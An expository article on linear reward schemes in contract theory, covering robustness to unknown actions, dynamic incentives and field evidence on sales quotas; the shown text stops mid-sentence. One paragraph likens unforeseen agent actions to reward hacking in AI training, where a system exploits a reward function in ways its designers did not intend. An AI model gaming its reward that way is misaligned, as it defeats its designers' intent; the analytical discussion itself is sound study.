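# Linear reward schemes for agents whose possible actions are not fully known

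## The problem: rewarding an agent whose options cannot be listed

A linear reward scheme pays an agent a fixed fraction of whatever result the agent produces. Examples include a salesperson's 10% commission and a sharecropper's half of the harvest. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party (the principal) should reward another (the agent) when the principal can see the result of the work but not the work itself. Most of contract theory assumes that the principal has a full list of what the agent could do, with the cost and likely results of each option. In practice, few people who set rewards have such a list, so they must decide what to pay without knowing all of the agent's options.

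### Actions, output and contracts

Economists call this situation hidden action, or moral hazard. The agent takes an action and bears its cost, and the resulting output depends partly on chance. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) has the cleanest version of the model for incomplete lists of actions. It defines an action as a probability distribution $F$ over output paired with a cost $c$ to the agent. The model ignores what the agent physically does, so two ways of running a shop count as one action if they cost the shopkeeper the same and give the same odds of earning any given amount.

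A contract is a rule $w$ that states the payment $w(y)$ for each level of output $y$. A linear contract sets $w(y)=\alpha y$, where the share $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1; an affine contract adds a constant. The principal ends up with $y-w(y)$ and the agent with $w(y)-c$, where $c$ is the cost of the agent's action. Both are risk neutral, meaning they care only about averages, so 50 for certain is worth as much to them as a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing. The agent therefore takes the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. If two actions tie, the agent is assumed to take the one that is better for the principal. This convention is harmless when a slightly larger payment would break the tie anyway.

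The last assumption is limited liability, which means the payment can never fall below a fixed minimum, here zero. Without this assumption, there would be little left to solve. Holmström (2016) points out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that a principal who faces a risk-neutral agent could rent out the job, charging a fixed fee and letting the agent keep all the output. The agent would choose whatever action creates the most value, including actions the principal never thought of. But an agent who paid the fee and produced nothing would lose money, which limited liability forbids.

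### A bonus that works until the agent has another option

Suppose output can be 0, 100 or 200. The principal knows of one productive action, working, which costs the agent 25 and yields these amounts with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The agent can also idle, which costs nothing and yields nothing. Working produces 100 on average, so it creates a surplus of 75 for the two parties to divide.

The principal offers a bonus of 100, payable only if output reaches 200. An agent who works collects it a quarter of the time and so expects 25, which exactly covers the cost of working. Working and idling both leave the agent with zero on average, and in this tie the agent works. The principal keeps 100 − 25 = 75, which is the whole surplus, so no contract can do better if these are the only two actions.

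Now add an action that the principal did not know about. It costs nothing and yields 200 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Expected output | Cost to agent | Agent's payoff under the bonus | Principal's payoff under the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long shot | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent prefers the long shot, which is worth 1 to the agent but reduces the principal's payoff from 75 to 1.

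The principal could try to fix this by raising the bonus. At 105, working brings the agent 1.25 and the long shot only 1.05, so the agent chooses to work again and the principal keeps 73.75. But if the agent also had a costless 2% chance of 200, taking it would bring the agent 2.10 and leave the principal with 1.90. If the principal knew every long shot, it could set the rewards so that the agent preferred working to each of them. It can't do this reliably when some long shots are unknown.

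The shape of the bonus is only partly responsible for this. A quarter share of output also pays a working agent 25 on average and leaves the principal 75, and it too fails against the 1% long shot, which gives the agent 0.50 and the principal 1.50. Neither contract gives the agent a positive reason to work. But the shape matters a great deal for how much protection the principal can get by paying more. Carroll proved that, under his assumptions, some linear contract gives a guarantee at least as good as that of any other contract.

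People who train AI systems face a similar problem. They score an agent's behaviour with a reward function, and training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well, whether or not anybody foresaw it. The field calls it reward hacking when behaviour scores well but is bad by the designer's own standards, and the long shot above has much the same form. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that designers intend a reward function to be right in every state of the world but it turns out to be wrong in some, much as contracts between people leave cases out. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) attributes this to real applications being too complex for anyone to generate all the possibilities and attach the right reward to each, a reason that would apply equally to an employer. More recent work, such as *Reward Shaping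 for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), explicitly models the designer and the trained system as principal and agent. The parallel is imperfect, partly because a designer pays nothing for the reward.

### Why textbook contracts are so finely tuned

The bonus of 100 fairly represents the theory. In the standard method, which goes back to the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983, the principal finds the cheapest payments that would make the agent choose each known action, then picks the action that leaves the principal with the most. Choosing the cheapest payments tunes the scheme to the known actions, because any slack in the agent's incentive is money the principal could have saved, and the method removes it.

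Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, work through an example in which output is worth 0, 1 or 7. Besides idling, the agent can take a middling action, which costs 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability, or a better one, which costs 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The optimal contract pays 3 when output is 7 and nothing when it is 1. The agent takes the better action, and the principal's expected payoff is 3.5. But the agent expects exactly 0.5 from either action, so the contract works only if the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favor. If the middling action actually costs 0.9, the agent switches to it and the principal's expected payoff drops to 2.5. A 10% error about the cost of an action the principal never meant to induce therefore reduces the payoff by more than a quarter.

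Why does this contract pay only at 7? Because 7 is the outcome that best separates the two productive actions. It is 5/3 times as likely under the better action as under the middling one, whereas an output of 1 is only a third as likely. Economists call this number the likelihood ratio, and it governs textbook contracts quite generally. In the version that Holmström presents, the agent dislikes risk and chooses between low and high effort, with probability densities $f_L$ and $f_H$ over output $x$. The cheapest payment $s(x)$ that induces high effort satisfies

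$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))}=\lambda+\mu\left(1-\frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right),$$

where $u'$ is the value to the agent of a little more money and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants. Since extra money matters less to an agent who already has plenty, the left side grows with the payment. So the payment is high at outputs that are likelier under high effort and low at outputs that are likelier under low effort. The amount of output has no influence except through the ratio. The principal pays like a statistician weighing evidence, which is strange, because in the model the principal already knows which effort the contract will induce.

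This leads to some odd contracts. Suppose that each density has two humps, one for bad times and one for good times. A fairly high output may then be evidence that times were good and the agent slacked, and the optimal contract pays less for it than for some lower output. In an example by the economist James Mirrlees, output is effort plus normally distributed noise, so a very low output is overwhelming evidence of low effort. The principal can then use a contract that nobody writes in practice, which pays a flat wage and threatens an enormous punishment if output falls below some very low cutoff. If there is no limit to how badly off the agent can become, the principal can get as close as desired to the result that would be possible if effort were visible, by lowering the cutoff and making the punishment harsher.

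Holmström attributes the complexity to the principal having many more choices than the agent. The agent in these models chooses a single number, effort, while the principal chooses a separate payment for every possible output and can therefore exploit every small regularity in the output distributions. This works only if the agent cannot choose distributions outside the model.

Most contracts in actual use are much plainer. Carroll notes in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, a short account for computer scientists, that fixed percentages are particularly common. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, also contrasts the finely tuned contracts of theory with the simple linear ones used in practice. The likelihood ratio does not explain this, because workers in very different trades earn piece rates, and Holmström rejects the idea that all those trades happen to have similar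 likelihood ratios. In the example with outputs 0, 1 and 7, the best fixed share leaves the principal 3, while the optimal contract leaves 3.5, so a principal who trusted the model would give up a seventh of the payoff by choosing the fixed share.

Carroll proposes that the many people who use linear rules know something the model omits, rather than that they are losing money. The model leaves out uncertainty about the agent's options, the chance that the agent has "tricks up his sleeve". Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had already guessed in 1987 that linear rules are popular because they are robust. They also suspected that this could not be shown properly with a traditional Bayesian model, in which the principal attaches a probability to everything unknown.

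### Scoring a contract by its worst case

Carroll therefore does without probabilities over the agent's options. The principal knows a set $A_0$ of actions that the agent certainly has. The true set $A$ may be any set that contains $A_0$, and the principal has no view on which of these is likely. The guarantee of a contract is the lowest expected payoff that it can leave the principal,

$$V_P(w)=\inf_{A\supseteq A_0}V_P(w\mid A),$$

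where $V_P(w\mid A)$ is the principal's expected payoff when the agent picks the best action for itself out of $A$. The maxmin criterion selects the contract with the highest guarantee.

By this measure the bonus of 100 is worthless. Any costless chance of reaching 200, however slim, lures the agent away from work, and the principal's payoff shrinks along with the chance. Bigger bonuses at 200 do little better. Under a bonus of $b$, working is worth $b/4-25$ to the agent, so a costless long shot tempts the agent as soon as its probability of success exceeds $1/4-25/b$. At that point the principal is left with about

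$$(200-b)\left(\frac14-\frac{25}{b}\right).$$

This expression has a maximum of about 4.3, at a bonus of roughly 141. So no bonus of this kind can guarantee the principal more than about 4.3 out of a surplus of 75.

The criterion is severe because it gives a far-fetched action as much weight as a likely one. A principal with good information about the odds would not be using that information. Carroll does not insist on a literal reading. He suggests that people who cannot write down their decision problem in full may be content with a rule that does reasonably well across a range of rough models.

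Worst-case arguments for sharing are in fact several decades older. Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, considered a landlord who must announce a reward rule without knowing how costly the worker finds it to produce, and they arrived at the 50–50 split familiar from sharecropping. In the basic case, which the discussion paper of the year before (Hurwicz and Shapiro (1977)) sets out in detail, producing $y$ costs the worker $ay^2$, and the landlord knows nothing about $a$ except that it is positive. Chance plays no part. A worker who keeps a share $k$ maximises $ky-ay^2$ and so produces $k/2a$, which leaves the landlord

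$$\frac{k(1-k)}{2a}.$$

The landlord's payoff is largest at $k=1/2$ for any value of $a$, and there it equals $1/(8a)$. A landlord who knew $a$ and could use any rule could get arbitrarily close to the entire surplus, $1/(4a)$. An equal split therefore guarantees the landlord half of the most they could get from any possible worker. The hard part of the paper is proving that no other rule guarantees as large a fraction, even among rules with kinks and jumps.

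If $a$ can be arbitrarily large, the worker may produce next to nothing, so every rule has a worst-case gain of zero. Hurwicz and Shapiro therefore had to use a fraction, the landlord's gain divided by the best gain possible under full information. Carroll can use expected profit itself because his principal knows of at least one action that creates a surplus, which sets a minimum on what the agent can earn when the share is high enough.

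The ratio criterion penalises a contract for whatever it fails to capture from an agent who turns out to be unexpectedly productive, while Carroll's guarantee does not. Carroll calls the choice between the two a matter of taste, and the ratio is still in use. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), on paying for noisy experiments, looks for contracts that guarantee the principal a fraction of total surplus. The figure of one half, however, depends on how little Hurwicz and Shapiro's landlord knows. If the landlord knows an upper or a lower bound on $a$, some other rule does at least as well as the equal split with every possible worker, and better with some.

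## When the agent can time its effort

An agent who works for a quarter or a year sees results come in and can speed up, slow down or hold a sale back until next month. A principal who considers only "working" and "idling" leaves all these plans off the list of actions. The agent's freedom to adjust as it goes is a large part of the reason for linear pay in Holmström and Milgrom (1987), *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*.

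### Mirrlees's punishment stops working halfway through

Their starting point was Mirrlees's flat wage with an enormous punishment for very low output. It belongs to a model without limited liability, in which the agent dislikes risk. Suppose output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and effort raises its mean from 0 to 1 at a cost to the agent of 1 unit of utility. If the principal punishes any output below a cutoff $z$, effort lowers the chance of punishment from $\Phi(z)$ to $\Phi(z-1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The smallest penalty that makes effort worthwhile is therefore

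$$P=\frac{1}{\Phi(z)-\Phi(z-1)}.$$

| Cutoff | Penalty needed | Chance that a working agent suffers it | Expected penalty for a working agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.4 | 1 in 44 | 0.167 |
| −3 | 759 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.024 |
| −5 | 3.5 million | 1 in a billion | 0.0035 |

The last column shows how much the principal must compensate the agent through a higher wage, since the agent would otherwise turn the job down. This amount shrinks towards zero as the cutoff falls, so the principal pays for little more than the effort.

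Now suppose the agent sees its output at the halfway point. Effort in each half costs 0.5 and adds 0.5 to the mean, the noise splits evenly between the halves, and the cutoff is −3. If the agent works in the first half, produces the average amount, 0.5, and then idles, its chance of ending below −3 is about 1 in 2.7 million. Its expected penalty is then roughly 0.0003, while idling saves it 0.5.

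The agent can foresee this at the start, which makes things worse for the principal. Its best plan is to idle through the first half and work in the second only if output has dropped below about −0.74 by then, which happens about 15% of the time. The scheme therefore induces hardly any effort, though it previously came within a few percent of the ideal.

Holmström gives a more ordinary example, a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If the target is out of reach near the end of the month, the salesperson may push potential sales into the next month to get a head start. A salesperson who has already met the target may do the same.

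### Two periods and one bonus

A smaller example shows how an agent works out such a plan. In each of two periods, the agent succeeds with probability 0.6 if it makes an effort and 0.2 if it doesn't, and effort costs 10. The agent is risk neutral and sees the first result before the second period begins.

An agent paid 30 per success exerts effort in both periods. Effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success by 0.4, which adds 12 to the agent's expected pay. Both amounts are the same in the second period whatever the first result was.

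Suppose instead that the principal pays a single bonus of 30 for at least one success. To find the agent's plan, start with the last period and work backwards:

- After a success, the agent already has the bonus. Effort would gain it nothing, so it idles, and its position is worth 30.
- After a failure, effort is worth 0.6 × 30 − 10 = 8 and idling is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6. The agent works, and its position is worth 8.
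- In the first period, effort is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 8 − 10 = 11.2, and idling is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4. The agent idles.

So the agent idles first and works only after a failure. It loses less from a first failure than it might appear, because it still has a second chance to earn the same bonus.

Pay per success costs the principal 36 on average and the bonus costs 20.4, so part of the drop in effort comes from paying less. The table also includes a bonus of 43, which costs about as much as pay per success, and a bonus of 60 that the agent receives only for two successes.

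| Scheme | When the agent works | Expected successes | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per success | Always | 1.20 | 36.0 |
| 30 for at least one success | Second period, after a failure | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| 43 for at least one success | First period, then only after a failure | 0.96 | 36.1 |
| 60 for two successes | First period, then only after a success | 1.04 | 21.6 |

At equal cost, the bonus for at least one success still produces a fifth fewer successes than pay per success. Raising the bonus would not fix this, because an agent who has already earned it has no reason to keep working.

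The last row limits what can be concluded from the example. The bonus for two successes also distorts the timing of effort, because the agent gives up after a first failure, but it costs far less than pay per success. Even if the principal cut the linear rate to 25, the lowest that induces effort, linear pay would cost 30. When a success is worth only 50 to the principal, the bonus of 60 is slightly better than linear pay. The bonus is attractive because of the floor under the agent's pay, which the 1987 theorem does not have. The floor prevents the principal from taking back the excess that linear pay gives the agent. If the principal could take it back by lowering the base salary, constant effort would be the better choice whenever a success is worth more than 25, which is exactly when effort is worthwhile.

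### Why optimal pay is linear in the counts

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, one of several observable kinds of event happens in each period, and the agent's effort affects the odds. The agent sees everything that has happened so far before it chooses again. The principal pays at the end and may use the complete record, including the order of events. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that its dislike of a given gamble does not depend on how much money it already has. In formulas, its utility from money $m$ after an effort cost $c$ is

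$$u=-e^{-r(m-c)},$$

where $r$ measures risk aversion. The cost of effort is in money, like income the agent could have earned elsewhere.

The theorem is that the best contract keeps a count for each of $N$ kinds of event and pays a linear function of the counts:

$$w=\beta+\alpha_1 n_1+\dots+\alpha_N n_N.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times event $i$ occurred. If the only event that matters is a sale, the contract is a base salary plus a fixed commission per sale. The number of accounts does not grow with the number of periods, so a year of daily records may reduce to two or three totals.

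This proof also works backwards from the last period. In that period, the agent's past earnings multiply its utility by the same factor whatever it chooses, so they don't affect its choice. If the principal owes the agent more because of earlier results, it can add that amount as a lump sum to the same last-period contract. In the second-to-last period, a promise of an extra dollar later is worth exactly a dollar to the agent and costs the principal a dollar. That period therefore poses the same problem as the last, and so does every period before it. The principal uses the same one-period contract each time, and the sum of the payments is linear in the counts.

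In the two-period example, the smallest payment per success that induces effort from an agent with $r=0.02$ is about 26.9, a little above the 25 that a risk-neutral agent needs. This minimum is the same in both periods, and in the second it doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeded in the first.

The principal ignores the order of events even though it could use it. This appears to contradict Holmström's own principle that pay should depend on any signal carrying extra information about effort. He explains that the principal wants the same effort throughout, and the timing of sales is irrelevant for that purpose. Pay that is linear in counts also need not be linear in money. If customers can buy one unit or two, the payment for a two-unit sale may be more or less than twice the payment for a one-unit sale.

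### Continuous time and the size of the share

Pay becomes linear in output itself when the periods become very short. Output then builds up over a year as a Brownian motion, a path subject to random shocks at every instant. Over a short time $dt$, it grows by $e\,dt$ on average, with variance $\sigma^2dt$, where $e$ is the agent's current effort. The agent watches the path and can change $e$ at any time. The best contract is linear in total output for the year, and under it the agent keeps its effort constant.

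The result allows a shortcut that economists have used ever since. The principal can solve the dynamic problem by pretending that the agent chooses effort once, that output is $x=e+\varepsilon$ with normal noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$, and that only contracts of the form $\alpha x+\beta$ exist. In a true one-shot problem, restricting contracts to this form would be a mistake, because Mirrlees's scheme would do better.

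Let effort cost $ke^2/2$. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion values its uncertain pay at

$$\alpha e+\beta-\frac{k e^2}{2}-\frac{r\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The last term is the sum the agent would give up to be rid of the risk. The agent sets $e=\alpha/k$, where an extra unit of effort costs as much as it earns. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)e-\beta$ on average. Since $\beta$ only moves money between the two, the principal does best by choosing the share that maximises their combined surplus,

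$$\frac{\alpha}{k}-\frac{\alpha^2}{2k}-\frac{r\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\alpha^*=\frac{1}{1+rk\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose output is in thousands of dollars, $r=0.05$ and $k=0.02$. If effort were visible, the agent would produce 50 at a cost of 25, leaving a surplus of 25.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Share | Effort | Combined surplus |
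|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 45.5 | 22.7 |
| 20 | 71% | 35.7 | 17.9 |
| 40 | 38% | 19.2 | 9.6 |

The share falls as the noise grows because a larger share puts more risk on the agent, who wants compensation for it. A lower $k$ makes the agent respond more strongly to pay, so a higher share is worthwhile. A risk-neutral agent gets a share of 1, which amounts to renting the job to the agent. Limited liability would rule out both this contract and the linear contracts in the table, since normal noise can push output, and so the agent's pay, below any floor.

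The formula does not match real pay very well on the effect of risk. A 2002 review by Canice Prendergast found little correlation between risk and the strength of incentives, and where there was one, incentives were often stronger when risk was higher. Holmström's answer is that $\sigma^2$ stands for errors in measuring the agent's work. A volatile business is risky in another sense, because conditions keep changing, and the principal gains from an agent who responds to them. This is a reason to give the agent a higher share, but it also means that the principal can't set $\alpha$ by plugging the variance of sales into the formula.

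### Is it the rich set of actions that does the work?

Holmström and Milgrom attribute their result partly to the agent's wide range of strategies, which lets the agent undermine and exploit complicated rules. The working-paper version, Holmström and Milgrom (1985), starts from the hypothesis that linear schemes should appear wherever agents have many actions to choose from. Carroll disagrees and attributes the result to the model's stationary structure, meaning that the best incentives from any moment onwards do not depend on what has happened before.

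One way to judge is to remove each ingredient in turn. If the agent keeps all its freedom but becomes less wary of risk as it earns more, the last-period problem depends on earlier results. The best contract then generally depends on them too, and the argument for linear pay no longer holds. Carroll is therefore right to the extent that freedom alone is not enough to justify linear pay.

Linear contracts also stop being optimal if the agent can change its effort only at fixed dates, even when the dates are so numerous that the model is close to continuous time. Holger Mueller found this in 2000, as *Tractability and Detail-Neutrality in Incentive Contracting* (Edmans and Gabaix, 2008) reports. Between two dates the agent controls only the mean of a normal distribution, so Mirrlees's punishment works again. Martin Hellwig and Klaus Schmidt showed in 2002 that linear contracts are optimal again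 in discrete time if the agent can secretly destroy profits and the principal sees only the final total.

Linearity in this model therefore needs both ingredients. Holmström credits Michael Harrison with the observation that an agent who adjusts continuously can produce essentially any distribution of final output by steering the path of output as it goes. The principal can therefore no longer rely on the properties of the normal distribution that Mirrlees used.

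Even so, this is a weaker kind of robustness than in Carroll's model, where the agent may have actions the principal has never thought of. Holmström and Milgrom's principal knows the agent's risk aversion, its costs and the noise, and could in principle write down every plan the agent might follow. The linear contract is optimal for that known set of plans, but has no guarantee if the set is wrong.

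Even without these assumptions, a seller who earns the same commission on every unit, whenever it is sold, gains nothing by moving a sale from one month to another, except getting the money sooner. This is true whatever the seller's attitude to risk and whether or not the contract is optimal. A constant commission doesn't ensure steady effort, though, because a seller who has had a very good year may still take December off.

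### Linear pay without the special assumptions

Edmans and Gabaix derived simple contracts without assuming constant risk aversion, normal noise or continuous time by changing the order of events. In each period of their model, the agent sees the noise before choosing its effort, and the principal observes only the sum of the two. The agent still bears risk because it doesn't yet know the next period's noise.

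The last period shows why this helps. Suppose the principal wants effort $a^*$ whatever the noise $\eta$ turns out to be, and effort costs the agent $g(a)$ in money. The agent knows $\eta$ by now and so faces no more uncertainty. Whatever its attitude to risk, it simply maximises

$$w(a+\eta)-g(a).$$

For $a^*$ to be the best choice, the slope of the contract at output $a^*+\eta$ must equal $g'(a^*)$, the marginal cost of effort. This must hold for every possible $\eta$, so the slope is the same at every level of output and the contract is a straight line. Working backwards extends the argument to earlier periods.

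If effort $e$ costs the agent $ke^2/2$ with $k=0.02$, as above, a principal who wants effort of 40 must set the slope at 0.02 × 40 = 0.8. The noise distribution and the agent's risk aversion affect only the constant, which must be large enough for the agent to take the job.

The contract's straight line depends on effort costing the agent money. If effort instead takes leisure, say, and each extra dollar matters less to a richer agent, then high output early on weakens the incentive to keep working, so the contract must become steeper at high output. When the cost of effort grows in proportion to pay, which Edmans and Gabaix think suits chief executives, the percentage change in pay is linear in output.

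Their assumptions are weaker in some respects and stronger in others. They find the cheapest way to induce an effort level that the principal has already chosen, whereas the formula $1/(1+rk\sigma^2)$ also accounts for how much effort is worth inducing. They can determine the effort level too when the output at stake is very large compared with the agent's pay, as it is for the head of a big company, because maximum effort is then worth its cost. They also assume that the agent sees the noise before acting and so knows exactly what its effort will yield, which is unusual. This assumption fits a manager deciding how much of a known cash flow to divert better than a salesperson who has not yet heard from the customer. However, they obtain the same form of contract in continuous time, where noise and effort occur together.

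### Quotas and the end of the quarter

Many firms pay salespeople in a way that rewards good timing. Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) cite a survey of *Fortune* 500 companies in which 95% used sales plans with a quota, a threshold below which salespeople earn no variable pay. Linear pay may be common in the economy, but it is not the norm in sales, so sales is a good place to look for timing games.

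Oyer, in *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, looked for signs of this timing in the accounts of manufacturing firms. Since firms end their fiscal years in different months, he could separate the effect of the fiscal year from that of the seasons. Sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. In many industries average prices also fell towards the end of the year, though not by enough to explain the whole pattern. We would expect these results if salespeople were chasing annual quotas, but company totals cannot show who moved which sales, or whether people just worked harder as the deadline approached.

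Data on individual deals give more direct evidence of the mechanism. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studies a leading vendor of business software whose commission rate rose with the amount a salesperson sold. According to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), the dataset covers close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, at about $350,000 each. A typical quarterly schedule in this industry pays 2% on sales of $100,000, 5% on $500,000 and 8% on $1 million, rising to 25% on $8 million, according to *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (Managerial Econ, 2013).

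If the rate applies to everything sold in the quarter, two $500,000 deals together earn the salesperson $50,000 in commission if they close in separate quarters and $80,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson can therefore gain $30,000 by hurrying or delaying one of them, and the obvious way to hurry a customer is to offer a discount. The salesperson loses only the commission on the discount, so the vendor bears nearly all of it. Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. He estimated the cost to the vendor at 6–8% of revenue.

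Kishore and colleagues persuaded a drug company in an emerging market to replace its quarterly bonus with a commission in October 2008, and they tracked 458 sales territories for 18 months before and after the change. The old bonus was worth about 2.5% of the quota. The commission was 8.33% of sales above a threshold set at 70% of the old quota, so a team that sold exactly the old quota earned the same under both schemes. With a quota of 100, the payout for selling 85 rose from nothing to 1.25, and the payout for selling 120 rose from 2.5 to about 4.2.

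Sales per person rose by about 24%, with the largest gains among the weaker sellers, many of whom had little hope of reaching the old quota. Under both plans, salespeople unlikely to reach the threshold pushed sales into the next quarter and those close to it pulled sales forward, but they did both more under the bonus. But the commission also made salespeople neglect tasks that did not affect their pay, a problem that arises whenever an agent divides its effort among several tasks.

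The 24% figure calls for some caution because the firm switched every territory at once, leaving no control group, and the market had been growing at double-digit rates for years. The estimate depends on how well the statistical analysis accounts for that growth. The evidence on timing is less affected by this problem because it comes from how salespeople behaved at different distances from their quota. The new plan was also not fully linear, since it paid nothing below the threshold, and it did not end the games.

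Quotas can also distort timing across years. In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Misra and Nair modelled 87 salespeople at a contact lens manufacturer over three years and allowed for "ratcheting", in which good sales now lead to a higher quota later. Ratcheting can undermine even a constant commission, because a sale today makes future pay harder to earn. The firm adopted changes based on their model, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year.

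Some of the evidence favours bonuses. Steenburgh (2008) examined individual sales records at a seller of office equipment and concluded that lump-sum bonuses mainly made people work harder and had much less effect on when they booked their sales, so an end-of-quarter spike is not proof of gaming. In *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013) found that quarterly bonuses keep the sales force on track for its annual quotas.

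The only randomised experiment in this group of studies varied the timing of pay rather than its shape. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive the same sales bonus either afterwards or in advance, with the firm reclaiming the advance if they missed the target. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5%, or $45 million in revenue over four months, which the researchers attribute partly to stronger incentives for gaming. If agents cared only about the final payment and planned perfectly, the date of payment would have made almost no difference, and they would have had no use for a pacer.

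## Setting the share when some actions are unknown

In Carroll's model, unlike Holmström and Milgrom's, the principal can rely only on the agent getting at least as much as the best of the known actions would give him. Carroll derives from this a minimum for the principal's payoff, and proves that no contract gives a higher minimum than the best fixed share.

### What a fixed share guarantees

Suppose the contract pays a share $\alpha$ of output. Call the most that the agent can expect from the known actions, after costs, its known payoff, and write it $U_0$. The guarantee takes three steps:

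1. The agent can always fall back on a known action, so the action it chooses must leave it at least $U_0$ after costs. Costs are never negative, so its expected payment is at least $U_0$ as well.
2. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)y$ whenever it pays $\alpha y$, so its payoff is always $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the payment.
3. The principal therefore expects at least

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,U_0 .$$

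In Carroll's example, the agent gets a third of output and has a known action worth 400 to it. The principal keeps twice what it pays the agent, so it can count on at least 800.

In the running example, working costs the agent 25 and yields 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A half share pays the agent 50 on average for working, or 25 after costs. The agent will switch to another action only if that action pays it at least 25 on average, and the principal, who keeps the other half, then also gets at least 25. The 1% chance of 200 that made the bonus of 100 fail pays the agent only 1 on average under a half share, so the agent keeps working.

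The bound is also exact. If the agent has a costless action with a 51% chance of producing 100, it will take that action, because its half share is worth 25.5 on average, slightly more than 25. The principal gets the same. As the chance falls towards 50%, the principal's payoff falls towards 25.

| Share | Agent's known payoff | Guarantee | Principal's payoff if there are no unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|
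| 25% | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 30% | 5 | 11.7 | 70 |
| 40% | 15 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 60% | 35 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 75% | 50 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 90% | 65 | 7.2 | 10 |

A principal that trusted its list of actions would pay 25%, the lowest share at which the agent works. Paying 50% instead costs it 25 if the list is complete. Economists often assume that the principal knows everything and then restrict it to linear contracts to simplify the mathematics. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this practice, because the best linear contract for a known set of actions is generally not the one with the best guarantee.

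An unknown action can benefit the agent and still leave the principal worse off than under the known actions. The 51% chance of 100 makes the agent slightly better off but cuts the principal's payoff from 50 to 25.5. Novikov takes the theorem to mean that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal, which is too strong if the comparison is with the known actions. The fixed share does ensure that only an action that costs the agent less than working can do this kind of harm. If a new action costs at least as much as working and the agent still prefers it, it must pay the agent more on average. It must therefore produce more on average, so the principal gains too.

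A bonus does not protect the principal in this way. Suppose the principal pays 141 for an output of 200 and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the agent has an unknown action that costs 25, the same as work, and produces 200 with a 30% chance and nothing otherwise. The agent will prefer this action to work because it raises the chance of the bonus from 25% to 30%. Average output then drops from 100 to 60, and the principal's payoff drops from about 65 to about 18.

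### The formula for the share

Let the known action have average output $E$ and cost $c$. The agent's known payoff is $\alpha E-c$, so the guarantee is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}(\alpha E-c)=E+c-\alpha E-\frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

Raising the share has two effects. The principal gives away more of the output, which the term $\alpha E$ measures, but an unknown action must produce more before the agent will switch to it, which makes $c/\alpha$ smaller. Setting the derivative to zero gives $E=c/\alpha^2$, so

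$$\alpha^*=\sqrt{\frac{c}{E}},\qquad \text{guarantee}=\left(\sqrt{E}-\sqrt{c}\right)^2 .$$

With $E=100$ and $c=25$, the best share is 1/2 and the guarantee is $(10-5)^2=25$. The agent will not work for a share below $c/E$, which is 1/4 here. The best share is the geometric mean of that minimum and 1, so it is always higher than the share the principal would pay if it knew all the actions.

The formula uses only the average output and the cost of the known action, so the spread of output and the largest possible output do not matter. The cost has a large effect, as the next table shows for actions that all produce 100 on average.

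| Cost of the known action | Surplus | Best share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10% | 81 |
| 4 | 96 | 20% | 64 |
| 25 | 75 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 36 | 80% | 4 |

In Carroll's model, the agent is risk-neutral, and a costlier known action calls for a higher share because the share must make that action worth more to the agent than lower-cost alternatives. In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, $1/(1+rk\sigma^2)$, a higher cost parameter $k$ lowers the share. There, $k$ determines how much extra effort a higher share induces from an agent who must be compensated for risk.

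A principal will rarely know $c$ and $E$ exactly. Small errors lower the guarantee only slightly. If work really costs 27.5 rather than 25, the half share guarantees 22.5, compared with 22.6 for the best share at the true cost. Larger errors can lower it much more, especially when the principal underestimates the cost. At a cost of 50, the half share guarantees nothing, while a share of 71% would guarantee 8.6. Since the guarantee of any share rises with $E$ and falls with $c$, a principal who has only a range for each should use the lowest plausible output and the highest plausible cost in the formula.

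### Several known actions

When the principal knows of several actions, it should compute $\sqrt{E}-\sqrt{c}$ for each, pick the action with the highest value, and set the share at $\sqrt{c/E}$ for that action. Suppose the agent can also do a lighter or a more intensive version of the work:

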